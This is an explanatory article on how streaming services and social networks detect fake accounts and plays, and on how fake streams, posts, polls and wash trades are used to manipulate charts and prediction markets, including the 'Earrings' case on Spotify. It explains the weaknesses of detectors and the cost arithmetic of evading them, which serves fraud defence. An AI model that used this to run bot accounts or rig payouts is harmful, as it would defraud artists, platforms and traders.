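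AI makes it cheaper to imitate an ordinary user, but a bot that streams only as much music as a person does also earns only as much in royalties. At half a cent a stream, an account that plays 50 songs a day brings in $7.50 a month, which doesn't cover a $10 subscription. To profit at that rate, a fraudster needs cheaper accounts, such as places on family plans or hacked accounts. So even a check that a careful faker can pass reduces what each account is worth.

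### Shared devices and addresses

Accounts that one person controls often run on the same computer or connect from the same internet address. An address shared by hundreds of accounts is suspicious, but families, student residences and offices also share addresses, and a mobile network may put thousands of customers behind one. A shared address is therefore more useful as a signal when combined with others. The Korean chart operators bought many internet addresses for their virtual PCs because the music sites were checking addresses.

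Fraud sellers now advertise that they use AI to fake digital identities in bulk and "bypass anti-fraud systems", according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Their advertisements are weak evidence that the products work, but platforms learn about a device mostly from the data it sends, and faking that data with software costs far less than buying a thousand phones. Device data also does little against hacked accounts when the fake activity comes from the owner's own computer.

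### Accounts acting in step

By 2013 Facebook was running CopyCatch, which detects fake Likes without considering what individual accounts look like (Beutel, Xu et al., 2013). Convincing accounts were hard to get, so people who sold Likes for Facebook pages had to use the same accounts for many customers. CopyCatch therefore looks for at least *n* accounts that all Liked the same *m* pages, with the Likes for each page falling inside one time window. The windows for different pages can be months apart, so a group can't avoid detection by waiting between jobs.

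For security reasons, Beutel and colleagues illustrate the idea with limits that Facebook does not use: 20 accounts, five pages and one week. Suppose a seller has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers. With no detector, the seller could deliver 100,000 Likes. If the seller uses as many accounts as possible on each page in turn, the number of Likes that can go out at once is

(*m* − 1) × accounts + (*n* − 1) × pages − (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1)

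which comes to 4,000 + 1,900 − 76 = 5,824, or about 6% of the order. After that, most pages can gain fewer than 20 Likes a week. A cleverer plan might do better, but working out the best one was an open problem in mathematics that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz had posed in 1951.

Facebook's staff manually investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch caught in February 2013, and all 22 had produced Likes by deceit. Five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four from malware, stolen passwords or tricking users. So most groups used real people's accounts, whose profiles and devices would have looked normal. Facebook removed some of the users' Likes from the past month and stopped them from Liking pages for the next month.

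StarScout works the same way when it searches for groups of accounts that starred the same GitHub projects within 30 days. Both methods depend on accounts being scarce enough to reuse. If AI makes new accounts cheap enough to use only once or twice, they will no longer share enough targets to stand out as a group. StarScout's method also needs several targets, so it works against a seller with many customers or a royalty fraudster with many songs. Someone betting on a chart has only one song to promote, so their accounts don't need to share a second target, unless they rent them from a seller who also uses them for other customers.

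### Dense clusters

Fakers can disguise their accounts by having them also follow celebrities or review popular products. *FRAUDAR* deals with this camouflage by measuring how tightly a group of accounts and items is linked. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, give each group a score, which in its simplest form is

score = links inside the group ÷ number of accounts and items in the group

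The algorithm starts with all accounts and items, repeatedly removes the one with the fewest remaining links, and recalculates the score each time. It then reports the highest-scoring group it found. This may not be the best possible group, but Hooi and colleagues prove that its score is at least half the maximum.

In a toy example, four fake accounts each play the same four songs, whose owners paid for the plays, which makes 16 links between accounts and songs. For camouflage, each fake account also plays a different one of four ordinary songs, which adds four links. Eight real listeners each play one ordinary song, two listeners to a song, which adds eight more.

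| Stage | Accounts and songs left | Links left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 28 | 1.40 |
| The eight real listeners, with one link each, go first | 12 | 20 | 1.67 |
| The four ordinary songs now have one link each and go next | 8 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Removing any one of the rest | 7 | 12 | 1.71 |

The score peaks when only the four fake accounts and the four paid songs are left. Linking to ordinary songs as camouflage doesn't help the fake accounts, because it removes none of the links within their group. In the full version, a platform can give some links more weight, for example based on a review's text or the address it came from.

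Hooi and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1.47 billion follower links from Twitter in 2009. It found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts in which 68% of the possible links existed. Most of the accounts it caught had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers, compared with almost none in two control groups. Twitter had not detected the accounts the algorithm caught in seven years.

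Groups of fake accounts are harder to detect by their density when the faker has a very large number of accounts. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo in which three million "zombie fans" followed just 20 accounts. Only about three in a million of the possible links within that group existed, close to the figure for legitimate users. The share is low partly because the calculation includes every link the fans could have had with one another. But the paper also reports that *FRAUDAR* is weaker when fake accounts act less alike.

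Fake plays meant to win a chart bet are also hard for this algorithm to catch. If 10,000 accounts each play the same song once, the group has 10,000 links among 10,001 members, counting the song, so its score is just under 1. That is about half the score of the toy example with four fake accounts. A service could give repeated plays extra weight, but then devoted fans would also score highly.

### Links to known people

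Social networks can use friendships to detect fake accounts. Cao and colleagues' SybilRank assumes that fake accounts can easily befriend one another but have few friendships with real people. The platform gives a fixed amount of trust to some accounts it knows are real, and at each step every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The process stops after a limited number of steps, when little trust has reached the fakes through those few friendships. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks accounts by this score, with the lowest at the bottom. If the trust kept spreading, the scores would eventually even out across the whole network.

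Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Tuenti had 14 full-time employees checking accounts that users reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious, about 90% were fake, as were almost all of the top 50,000. To find the same 180,000 fakes through user reports, staff would have had to check 3.6 million accounts. At around 300 accounts an hour, that would take about 12,000 hours, compared with fewer than 700 to check SybilRank's 200,000.

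SybilRank catches fake accounts that are made in bulk and maintained cheaply. A language model can chat with strangers at almost no cost, which makes it easier for fake accounts to gain real friends, although people still have to accept the requests. Very new fake accounts also escape detection because they have too few friendships to be told apart from real newcomers (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020, *Friend or Faux*). SybilRank also needs mutual friendships, which most charts, review sites and streaming services don't have.

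### Judging the content

Platforms can also examine the song or review itself. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) describes a detector that finds the traces, usually inaudible, that particular song generators leave in the audio. Deezer says it misses about two AI tracks in every 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 tracks made by people. In a November 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. So software can still recognise AI music that almost nobody can identify by ear, at least when it comes from a familiar generator.

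Like detectors of AI-written reviews, a detector of this kind has to keep up with every new generator. It also can't detect whether anyone was listening, so Apple combines one with its checks on plays. According to Apple's *Stay one step ahead of stream manipulation*, Apple removes an AI-generated song when most of its plays are manipulated. This works well against somebody who needs a large catalogue of cheap songs, but it doesn't stop somebody from faking plays of a real musician's song to win a bet on it.

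Musicians can have to prove that they made their own work. The metal band Zao said in 2026 that its distributor, TuneCore, had accused it of using generative AI. Metal Anarchy's *Zao* (2026) reports that the band responded with a picture of its recording software and pointed out mistakes throughout the drum parts. TuneCore has since resolved the matter, but it is unclear why it flagged the band.

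### Tests for humans and the price of an identity

Many sites ask visitors to pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures with a bus. Current AI models can do both, and even before that, fakers could pay people to solve the puzzles. A CAPTCHA still takes a faker a little time and money for every account or action, so it can slow down a large operation, but it doesn't prove that anyone is human. Cao and colleagues suggest showing CAPTCHAs mainly to accounts near the bottom of SybilRank's list, which spares most real users the annoyance.

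A platform can raise the cost of an account by asking for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. In the earlier chart example, suppose each account can play the song only five times on the last day if it is to look like an ordinary fan. Adding 500,000 streams then takes 100,000 accounts. The bet pays $20,000 and the contracts cost $1,000, so the scheme loses money if each account costs more than 19 cents, even if it is certain to work.

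The faker could spread that cost by reusing the accounts for other bets, but the group would then begin to show the overlaps that CopyCatch searches for. The two defences work best together because a high price makes it expensive to discard accounts, while the search for groups makes it risky to keep them. Both work less well if stolen accounts are plentiful. Cao and colleagues cite a report that 1.5 million fake or hacked Facebook accounts were on sale in February 2010.

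Requiring payment doesn't stop royalty fraud on its own, since much of it runs on paid family plans. Asking for identity documents shuts out people who don't have them and creates a store of private data that others may steal.

Proof of personhood is meant to avoid some of these problems. It is a credential showing that its holder is a human being who has not already registered, ideally without revealing who they are. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues one after scanning a person's irises. A perfect credential would prevent a Sybil attack, because one person could not pose as 1,000, but people could still rent out their credentials or hand them to an AI agent. A faker who needed 100,000 accounts would have to pay 100,000 people, which is much harder to do cheaply and in secret. Theft would also remain a problem, as it was in the Korean chart case.

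Uploaders are easier to check than listeners because there are fewer of them and they expect to be paid. *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (TIME, 2026) reports that many services that deliver music to streaming platforms lack strong checks against impersonation. In January 2026, somebody put an AI song on the Spotify profile of the British singer Ormella, and fans wrote to ask her whether it was hers. IMPALA wants stricter identity checks on accounts that upload or earn on a large scale, and ways to recognise repeat offenders who move between services. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Spotify would soon put an "AI Personas" label on artist profiles created by AI. A label that relies on disclosure mostly helps listeners, because fraudsters have no reason to be truthful.

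### Following the money

Money is harder to fake than attention because every payment has a sender and a recipient. *Dupin* (2025), a system for quickly finding dense groups in very large networks, deals with fraud at Grab, a Southeast Asian payments and food delivery company. It can weight each link by the transaction amount, so that a small group of customers and sellers who keep paying one another large or regular sums stands out. This pattern is typical of people abusing coupons or rebates, and more convincing profiles or messages would not hide it because it is in the payments themselves.

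Apple also has good data on who is paying, since Apple Music has no free plan and many subscribers listen on devices that Apple sold them. Apple says that it checks every play and that well below 1% of streams are manipulated, among the lowest rates in the industry. This could mean that billing and device data make detection easier, but the figure includes only the manipulation that Apple catches, and Apple does not say how much either kind of data contributes.

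A streaming service can trace royalty fraud because the money goes to whoever uploaded the songs. In chart betting, the exchange pays the trader, and the streaming service sees only the fake plays. The exchange knows who bought the contracts but can't see which accounts played the song, so each company has only part of the evidence unless they share it.

### The base-rate problem

A detector that classifies most accounts correctly can still flag more people than bots. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are bots. Its detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the people. It therefore flags 9,500 bots and 19,800 people, so only about 32% of the flagged accounts are bots. This happens because the base rate, the share of all accounts that are bots, is low. With 99 people for every bot, even a 2% error rate among people produces more false flags than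 correct ones.

| Change to the example | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| The detector catches every bot | 10,000 | 19,800 | 34% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of people | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 10% of accounts are bots | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| Accounts must also fail a second, independent check with the same error rates | 9,025 | 396 | 96% |

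How rarely the detector flags real people matters most, and catching more bots hardly helps. A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but they often aren't. For example, a café that plays one album all day may fail both a test for long listening hours and a test for repetition.

Deezer's detector for AI music avoids the problem because its false alarm rate is very low. At Deezer's own error rates and June 2026 upload numbers, it would catch about 89,800 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than nine human-made ones. Even if only 1% of uploads were AI-made, about 99% of the tracks it flagged would be AI-made. Judging whether a person meant to listen is much harder, as with the fans who loop a new single all night.

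Cao and colleagues concluded that social networks should not suspend accounts based only on a detector's output. SybilRank ranks accounts by how likely they are to be fake, so staff can review the most suspicious first and stop when too many turn out to be real. Automatic penalties need a cutoff, and one that catches most fakes will also catch many real users.

### What happens after detection

The mildest response is to leave the account alone and stop counting its activity. Spotify cleans its public numbers every day, according to its *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*. According to Spotify's *All you need to know about artificial streaming*, fake streams earn no royalties, don't count towards charts and don't improve a song's place in recommendations. An innocent listener whose plays go uncounted loses nothing and may never notice, so this response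 suits doubtful cases. A faker also learns less about which accounts the filter caught than they would from a suspension.

| | Spotify | Apple Music | Deezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected fake streams | No royalties, and no effect on public counts or charts | The same, with the money returned to the pool | Removed from the royalty pool |
| Charge | €10 per track per month for flagrant cases, since April 2024 | 10% to 50% of the value of the fraud, up from 5% to 25% before February 2026 | None in its July 2026 announcement |
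| Removal | Repeated or extreme cases, and tracks that exist mainly to collect fake streams | As a last resort, including AI songs whose plays are mostly manipulated | AI tracks used for fraud, and AI tracks with no streams for six months |

Spotify charges the distributor or label a flat fee for each track with a very high rate of fake streaming. FUGA, a distributor, calls this the Artificial Streaming Fee. A flat fee is hard on schemes that spread their streams across many songs. If Smith's streams on YouTube Music in April 2023 had covered 200,000 songs, each song would have had about 400 plays and earned about $2, so a €10 charge per song would have cost several times what it earned. But the fee doesn't apply to tracks with lower rates of fake streaming, and it is trivial for a hit song.

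Apple's fine rises with the amount of fraud. If Apple catches half of a faker's streams, then for every $100 the streams would have earned, the faker collects $50 and owes a fine of up to $25, compared with $12.50 under the old maximum. 9to5Mac's *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming* reports that the fine comes on top of the lost royalties, and iDrop News' *Two Billion Fake Streams* attributes the increase to the surge in AI music. Ross's (2026) *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year* reports that Apple refused to pay for two billion streams in 2025, worth about $17 million. A Journal of Musical Things' *Apple Music is cracking down on streaming fraud* describes the fines as falling on distributors that facilitate fraud, which gives distributors a reason to be careful about whose music they accept.

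Withholding royalties for fake streams works even if detection is slow, because services pay royalties some time after the streams. Charts need to be checked faster, because people act on them as soon as they appear. Spotify corrected the count for Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" only after the song had topped its daily chart and Kalshi had paid out. A source at Spotify told The Hollywood Reporter that the company would add more checks before publishing its charts, according to The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026).

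### Artists penalised for streams they did not buy

Artists who have done nothing wrong can face penalties for two reasons. Sometimes the detector is mistaken and the listeners were real. In other cases the streams were fake, but somebody else sent them. Fraudsters add ordinary songs to the playlists their bots play so that the playlists look normal. If a playlist has 10 songs whose owners paid for fake streams and 40 added as cover, a detector that correctly identified every fake stream would flag all 50 tracks, including 40 by artists who knew nothing about the fraud.

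EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* confirms that this happens. The distributor has seen Spotify issue €10 fines for tracks that somebody else had put on bot-driven playlists, and its terms pass the fine on to the artist. For a small act, €10 is roughly what 2,000 streams earn. TuneCore's *I didn't pay for streams, why am I being charged a penalty?* tells artists in this position that Spotify's fraud team has found a high number of artificial plays, which may be true but does not show who bought them.

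For artists, having their music removed is worse than paying the fine. WUNC's *Raleigh's Jack The Radio's latest album removed from Spotify* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the distributor for Jack The Radio, a North Carolina band, told the band that Spotify had seen suspicious plays and that its newest album would be deleted. The singer, George Hage, said the email did not name the song. The Texas songwriter Jonathan Terrell lost his 2020 album *Westward* the same way. He posted about it on 8 December 2025, dozens of people responded, and the album was back the next day. Saving Country Music's *Jonathan Terrell’s Album Was Pulled From Streaming. He Took It Personal* (2025) lists four other acts whose albums returned after the site reported on them or their cases drew attention.

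These cases are good evidence that the appeals process works badly, because publicity seems to have achieved in a day what other musicians told Terrell they had failed to achieve in weeks or months. They don't show how often mistakes occur, because they come mostly from artists who complained publicly, and getting an album back doesn't prove that no one on the artist's side had bought streams. Spotify tells artists who think their streams are real to explain to their distributor how they promoted the music, and the distributor then takes it up with Spotify. The Music's *'How Could This Happen?'*, about Australian artists who denied similar accusations, reports that Spotify uses both automatic checks and manual reviews. Apple says a person always reviews a case before it takes anything down, but it also says it removes some AI songs "automatically".

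IMPALA supports fines if genuine artists are protected, and it wants services to explain why they removed streams. A detailed explanation would help innocent artists appeal, but it would also show fakers which patterns the filter detects. Services could reduce this risk by giving the details to the distributor or an independent reviewer instead of publishing them.

A chart bettor who boosts someone else's song avoids nearly all of these penalties, because the bettor has no royalties for the service to withhold and no catalogue for it to remove. Any fine goes to the song's label or distributor, which may pass it on to an artist who knew nothing about the bet.

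## Betting on charts and online attention

A streaming service has few ways to punish people who bet on its charts. The danger of manipulation became real in June 2026, when half a million fake streams sent a song to number one on Spotify's daily US chart while Kalshi had a contract open on which artists would reach the top spot.

### From listing to payout

Kalshi began offering contracts on Spotify's charts in October 2024. It did not need prior permission because an American exchange can certify for itself that a new contract complies with the law. In a letter dated 24 October, *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024), Kalshi told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission that trading would start the next day.

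According to the letter, prices run from one cent to 99 cents in one-cent steps, and traders can sell at any time before the close. They can bet that a song or artist will top the named chart or take the "no" side, which pays if that doesn't happen. Kalshi put its assessment of Spotify as a source in an appendix that it asked the regulator to keep confidential.

By 2026 Kalshi also had a broader monthly question, which other trading apps carried. In *Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?*, as listed in the crypto wallet app Solflare, an artist's contract pays if the artist is number one on any of Spotify's daily US charts that month. Several artists can win, so the prices can add up to more than a dollar. At one point Olivia Rodrigo stood at 95%, Drake at 21% and Kendrick Lamar at 12%. In Robinhood's *Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in May*, the contracts for five artists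 added up to $2.44.

Robinhood's listing gives Spotify as the resolution source, while Solflare's gives Billboard, which is probably a mistake because Billboard does not compile Spotify's daily charts. Kalshi's help page *Spotify Markets* says traders should use the charts on Spotify's website, not the ones in its mobile app.

The June contract seems to have fallen under *RANKLIST*, Kalshi's general terms for bets on published rankings. Under these terms, a contract expires early once an artist has met the condition, so winners need not wait until the end of the month. Kalshi takes the result from the source at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the expiration date and settles no later than the next day, unless it decides to review the outcome. Robinhood told holders of the May contract to expect their money within about an hour of the result.

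If the publisher corrects its ranking after expiration, the correction doesn't count. The 2024 letter and *STREAMRANK*, Kalshi's terms for streaming charts, have the same clause.

Under the June contract, a faker needed to succeed on only one of the month's 30 daily charts, but news reports often got this rule wrong. Both Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* and The Next Web describe a bet on the month's most streamed song, which would have been much harder to fake. "Earrings" jumped by 70%, or about half a million streams, which implies that it normally drew around 700,000 US streams a day. Half a million is 10% of the song's normal streams in a week and a little over 2% in a month, so it would rarely decide which song people streamed most in June.

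### "Earrings", day by day

Malcolm Todd first released "Earrings" on a 2024 mixtape. After the song regained popularity on TikTok, Columbia Records sent it to American pop radio on 14 April 2026. It was a real hit, spending weeks in the top five of Spotify's daily US chart. Michigan Public's *These three artists are poised to invade the top* (2026) listed it at No. 22 on the national singles chart on 10 July, Todd's best position so far. On Spotify's chart, a song in fourth place needs far fewer extra streams to reach No. 1 than a song in fortieth.

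| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The week before the jump | Traders on Kalshi put Todd's chance at about 2.5% |
| Sunday 28 June | "Earrings" is fourth on Spotify's daily US chart |
| Monday 29 June | Its streams rise by nearly 70%, and it takes first place for the first time |
| Tuesday 30 June | The trader Caleb Davies posts on X that the jump looks like "blatant fraud" |
| Wednesday 1 July | Davies posts his odds; Spotify removes more than 500,000 streams, and the song falls to fourth; Kalshi has already paid |
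| Thursday 2 July | News outlets report that Spotify wants its logo off Kalshi and Polymarket |
| Friday 3 July | Kalshi says that it is investigating |

Other accounts give different dates, partly because a daily chart appears after the day it describes. CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026) reports that the song reached number one on Wednesday, the day Spotify removed the streams. The trade site Complete Music Update puts the surge on Sunday, but that was the last normal day. Davies compared Sunday's streams with Monday's, and the song first reached number one on the chart for Monday.

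The reports also give different final positions for the song. It was fourth once Spotify had corrected the count. The Next Web reports that it settled at third, and Bland (2026), in *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams*, puts it tenth by Thursday night. The third and tenth places are probably from later days, and Bland, unlike the others, writes about the global chart.

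Nobody has reported exactly when Kalshi paid, but it must have been after Monday's chart appeared and before Spotify corrected it on Wednesday. The wrong number stood for a day or two at most, which was long enough because a single wrong reading could settle the contract.

Davies, who lives in Minneapolis, has made more than $1 million on Kalshi and Polymarket and analyses Spotify's data every day to place his bets. He is apparently also the "Gaeten Dugas" whom Garbage Day credits with spotting the jump, since he posts on X under a similar name. He already suspected fraud on other songs, and wrote that Todd had reached first place in what "also" appeared to be fraud. A first-person account on InGame, which seems to be his, describes two days of strange results for "Janice STFU" and "Man I Need", with all the excess streams coming from the US. The writer contacted Kalshi's chief executive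 and its head of enforcement, and asked the exchange not to pay out until it had investigated.

Davies was about as well informed as an outsider can be, but he couldn't correct the market by betting against Todd, because the contract settled on whatever the chart showed. He could only complain, and Spotify reportedly learned of the anomaly from him. Betting on a count therefore also gives some people a reason to check it.

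### Who bought the streams

Spotify has confirmed that the streams were artificial. Garbage Day's data, from the tracking site Kworb, shows that almost all of them came from the United States. Nothing suggests that Todd or his team took part.

Spotify has not said who bought the streams or why. Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) reports that Spotify acted after discovering that the surge coincided with suspicious wagers, and The Fader's headline, *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026), states the accusation as fact. Bland is more careful, writing that the traders' involvement "remains only an accusation".

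Some circumstantial evidence points to a bettor. The streams came in one burst on one song in one country, which suits a threshold payoff, and a bettor would not have minded that the song's royalties went to other people. The date also fits, because an any-day contract gets cheaper as the month runs out and fewer charts remain, so a bet on a long shot pays best near the end. But a fan or promoter who wanted a number one would have sent the same burst, and the date is only weak evidence against them.

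Accounts also differ on how much a bettor could have made. The Next Web says around 20 times the stake, and Benzinga says 30. Odds of 2.5% imply a price of 2.5 cents, which would pay 40 times the stake. But contracts trade in whole cents, so 2.5% is probably the midpoint between an offer to buy at 2 cents and an offer to sell at 3. A buyer at 3 cents would get 33 times the stake. A return of 20 times would fit a bettor whose own buying had pushed the average price up to 5 cents.

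At the invented price of $0.002 a stream used earlier, the half million streams would have cost $1,000. A trader who paid 3 cents per contract would have needed about 1,030 contracts to cover that. RANKLIST has a "position accountability level" of $25,000 for each artist and trader. If Kalshi counts every contract as a dollar, that level is 25,000 contracts, which would have cost $750 at 3 cents each and paid $25,000. An accountability level is softer than a limit, since it is the size at which an exchange may start asking a trader questions.

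These sums hold only if enough people were willing to sell. Bloomberg put trading in the June market at about $3 million across all artists, and how much of that went into Todd's contract is unknown.

Davies told Wired that Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, responded to his concerns by saying that only Spotify could confirm the use of bots. DeNault also suggested that Kalshi's traders may have copied traders on Polymarket. Davies answered that this was impossible, because Polymarket did not offer Todd in its market on that chart (Gil, 2026, *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*).

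Davies is right about that chart but not about Polymarket in general. Struct (2026), a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, shows "Earrings" among the options for the most streamed US song of one week in mid-June. That doesn't help DeNault much, since trading in that option came to $728. Copying would in any case explain only why people on Kalshi bought Todd's contract, not who paid for the streams.

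Kalshi could probably settle much of this, because it knows which accounts bought Todd's contract in the days before the jump, when they bought and how much they made. It has said it is investigating and in touch with Spotify, but it does not appear to have announced a result. The Fader wrote that Kalshi would likely reimburse the people who wrongly lost money, but there is no sign that it has.

Kalshi does publish the outcome of some cases. Its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), effective 28 August, concerns the former congressman George Santos. Santos traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address and made misleading statements about it. He made $17,839.57, and Kalshi banned him permanently and fined him $71,356, about four times his profit. His case was far easier than "Earrings" because the contract named the person who controlled the outcome. In "Earrings",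 whoever sent the streams could have traded under any name or let a friend trade.

Spotify asked both exchanges to remove its logo and to make clear that it had no partnership with them. By mid-July, a Polymarket contract on the top US song of 2026 carried a notice that Spotify had not endorsed it, according to Orrery's *Will Dai Dai*. The contract still used Spotify's data to decide the winner. In early July, Kalshi still listed dozens of contracts on Spotify and Billboard charts. It had commercial reasons to keep them. Its co-founder Luana Lopes Lara told Billboard in late April that trading in its music contracts had already passed $400 million that year.

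### One in 77 octillion

On 1 July, Davies posted that the jump was "a 11.24 sigma event", with odds of roughly one in 77 octillion (77 followed by 27 zeros) of happening by chance. Many news outlets repeated the number. The number is good evidence that something odd happened, but the odds themselves mean very little.

Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically stray from their average. Davies had a set of past changes in streams from a Sunday to the following Monday. The number of sigmas is

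(this change − average change) ÷ standard deviation of the changes

If the average change is near zero, a 70% jump with a z-score of 11.24 implies a standard deviation of about 6%, so streams usually changed by a few per cent between Sunday and Monday.

Turning sigmas into odds requires an assumption about how often extreme changes occur. Davies's figure matches the upper tail of the normal distribution, or bell curve, where the probability of anything beyond 11.24 sigma is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹. The normal distribution describes quantities that add up many small independent influences, such as people's heights. Song streams don't behave like that. A song's plays change little on most days, then can double overnight when it appears in a television series or a viral video.

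| Assumption about the changes | Chance of a rise at least this large |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1 in 77 octillion |
| Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, same standard deviation | about 1 in 6,800 |
| None beyond the average and the standard deviation | at most 1 in 127 |

The second row uses a standard textbook curve for data with occasional extreme values. There is no particular reason to think it fits Spotify's data, but it shows how much the probability depends on the choice of curve. At one in 6,800, a jump like this would occur on a 200-song chart about once every 34 Mondays. The last row uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution and gives the strongest conclusion that can be drawn from the number of sigmas alone.

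Even with the correct odds, the base-rate problem would remain. Suppose that, among popular songs, honest causes produce a jump this big on one song-day in 10,000, and fakers do so on one in 100,000. Ten in every eleven such jumps would then be honest, even though they would look as improbable on the bell curve as the faked ones.

The Todd jump was suspicious because nobody could find an honest cause. He had a new album in the charts at the time, which might have sent people to his older songs. But Garbage Day found nothing in his online presence or promotion that could explain a one-day leap that large, and hardly any of the extra listeners were outside the US. The sigma was useful as an alarm, and Spotify then confirmed the fraud from its own records. An exchange that wanted to withhold payment based on a sigma would need a much better model of how songs rise and fall, or it would keep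 freezing payouts on real hits.

### Contracts on mindshare

A stream is fairly well defined, since either a person chose to play the song or nobody did. Kalshi and Polymarket have also taken bets on "mindshare", a less definite score meant to measure a company's or topic's share of online conversation. The best-known producer of mindshare scores is Kaito AI, a data company that began by tracking what people on X (formerly Twitter) wrote about cryptocurrencies. Polymarket announced a partnership with Kaito for such "attention markets" in February 2026.

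In outline, mindshare is a topic's share of all the attention that the company measures:

mindshare = weighted attention to the topic ÷ weighted attention to all the topics tracked

Weighting posts matters because a plain count would be easy to inflate. Kaito's scoring has taken into account how much engagement a post gets, whether that engagement comes from respected accounts, and what the post says, which software has to judge. A sentiment score also measures whether posts are favourable. The exact formulas are proprietary.

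Suppose a contract pays out if a topic's mindshare reaches 3%, and the topic now has 200 of 10,000 units of attention, or 2%. Reaching 3% would take another 104 units. If a post by an unknown account counted as one unit, a language model could write the 104 posts needed for a few cents. If the formula gave unknown accounts a tenth of the weight, the faker would need 1,040 posts. Those would still cost almost nothing to write, but the faker would also need enough accounts to post them without looking like a campaign. The faker could instead pay a few respected users to mention the topic, and a bot detector wouldn't catch them because they are real people with real followers.

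Cheap text matters more for betting on online attention than for betting on charts, because fake posts directly add to mindshare and their wording affects measured sentiment.

People were inflating Kaito's scores for money before anyone could bet on them. In late 2024 the company launched Yaps, which gave X users points for posts about crypto projects. Projects then rewarded the users who ranked highest on their leaderboards, often with the projects' own tokens. Rewards rose roughly in proportion to posting, and users flooded X with repetitive posts and replies, many written by AI. In January 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed apps that pay users for posting for AI-generated junk and reply spam. He announced that X would no longer allow these apps and had cut off their access to its data feed, and Kaito closed Yaps.

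Garbage Day reports that the mindshare score was so easy to manipulate that the people who calculated it had to change their entire ranking system twice before they allowed bets. Garbage Day says the exchanges listed it anyway because mindshare was very popular on X for a few months.

The two overhauls could be a good sign, since Kaito noticed the problem and acted, but they differ from the frequent changes Spotify makes to its filters. When Spotify removes fake streams, it is trying to get closer to the number of times people played the song, which exists whatever Spotify does. Mindshare has no such underlying number. If Kaito halves the weight of replies, every score moves, and people can judge only whether the new scores seem more sensible, not whether they are more accurate. A trader is therefore betting on the formula as much as on the public's attention, and Kaito can change the formula.

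The arrangement also has one more party than chart betting. X holds the posts, Kaito turns them into a score, and the exchange pays out on the score. In January, a single announcement by X ended Kaito's main way of rewarding users, which shows how exposed Kaito and the exchange are to X's decisions.

### The fake poll

In August 2026 a phony company released polls for the American midterm elections, and people quickly suspected an attempt to manipulate prediction markets. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that a 21-year-old man was behind the polls. He called them "a short-term social experiment" to see how fast made-up figures would spread through news stories and social media, and said he was not trying to profit from the attention.

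If he had been, he would have been manipulating the price rather than the outcome. A contract on who wins a Senate seat pays according to the election result, and a false poll changes few votes, if any, so the profit would have to come from other traders' mistakes. Someone who bought 10,000 contracts at 40 cents, published a poll that moved the price to 45, and sold them all would make $500. Anyone still holding the contracts on election day would gain nothing from the poll.

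This kind of faker has to keep other traders believing the fake until the contracts are sold, but doesn't have to close a gap. Hanson and Oprea's argument applies here, since a trader who looks up the polling company and finds no trace of it can profit by selling at 45 cents. This offers some protection in a big election market with many careful traders, but less in a small local race where one poll may be the only information anyone has.

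The same fake poll would be more dangerous for contracts on polling averages, such as the president's approval rating, which exchanges also list. If the organisation that calculates the average included the fake poll, it would change the number that decides the payout, as the fake streams did. A careful trader would then lose money despite knowing the number was wrong, as Davies did. Polling averages usually include only pollsters with some track record, a safeguard Spotify can't apply to its listeners.

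### Fake trading volume

People also fake the counts that prediction markets publish. The most prominent is trading volume, the amount that traders have bought and sold. Newspapers quote it as a sign of how seriously to take a market's forecast, and traders prefer busy markets. People inflate it with wash trades, in which one person controls both sides and so takes no risk. If two accounts with the same owner trade the same 1,000 contracts ten times at 50 cents each, they add $5,000 to the volume and end with the same holdings. British borrowers inflated the money supply in much the same way when they put their bank loans straight back on deposit.

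Columbia University researchers Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much wash trading happens on Polymarket in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, which identifies the wallets involved but not their owners. An honest trader may well sell a position before the event happens, so early selling alone proves nothing. The researchers therefore looked for wallets that regularly opened positions and closed them by trading with other wallets that did the same. Their method scores each wallet partly by the scores of its trading partners and repeats the calculation until suspicious groups stand out. Searches for fake accounts on social networks similarly find groups that mostly deal with one another.

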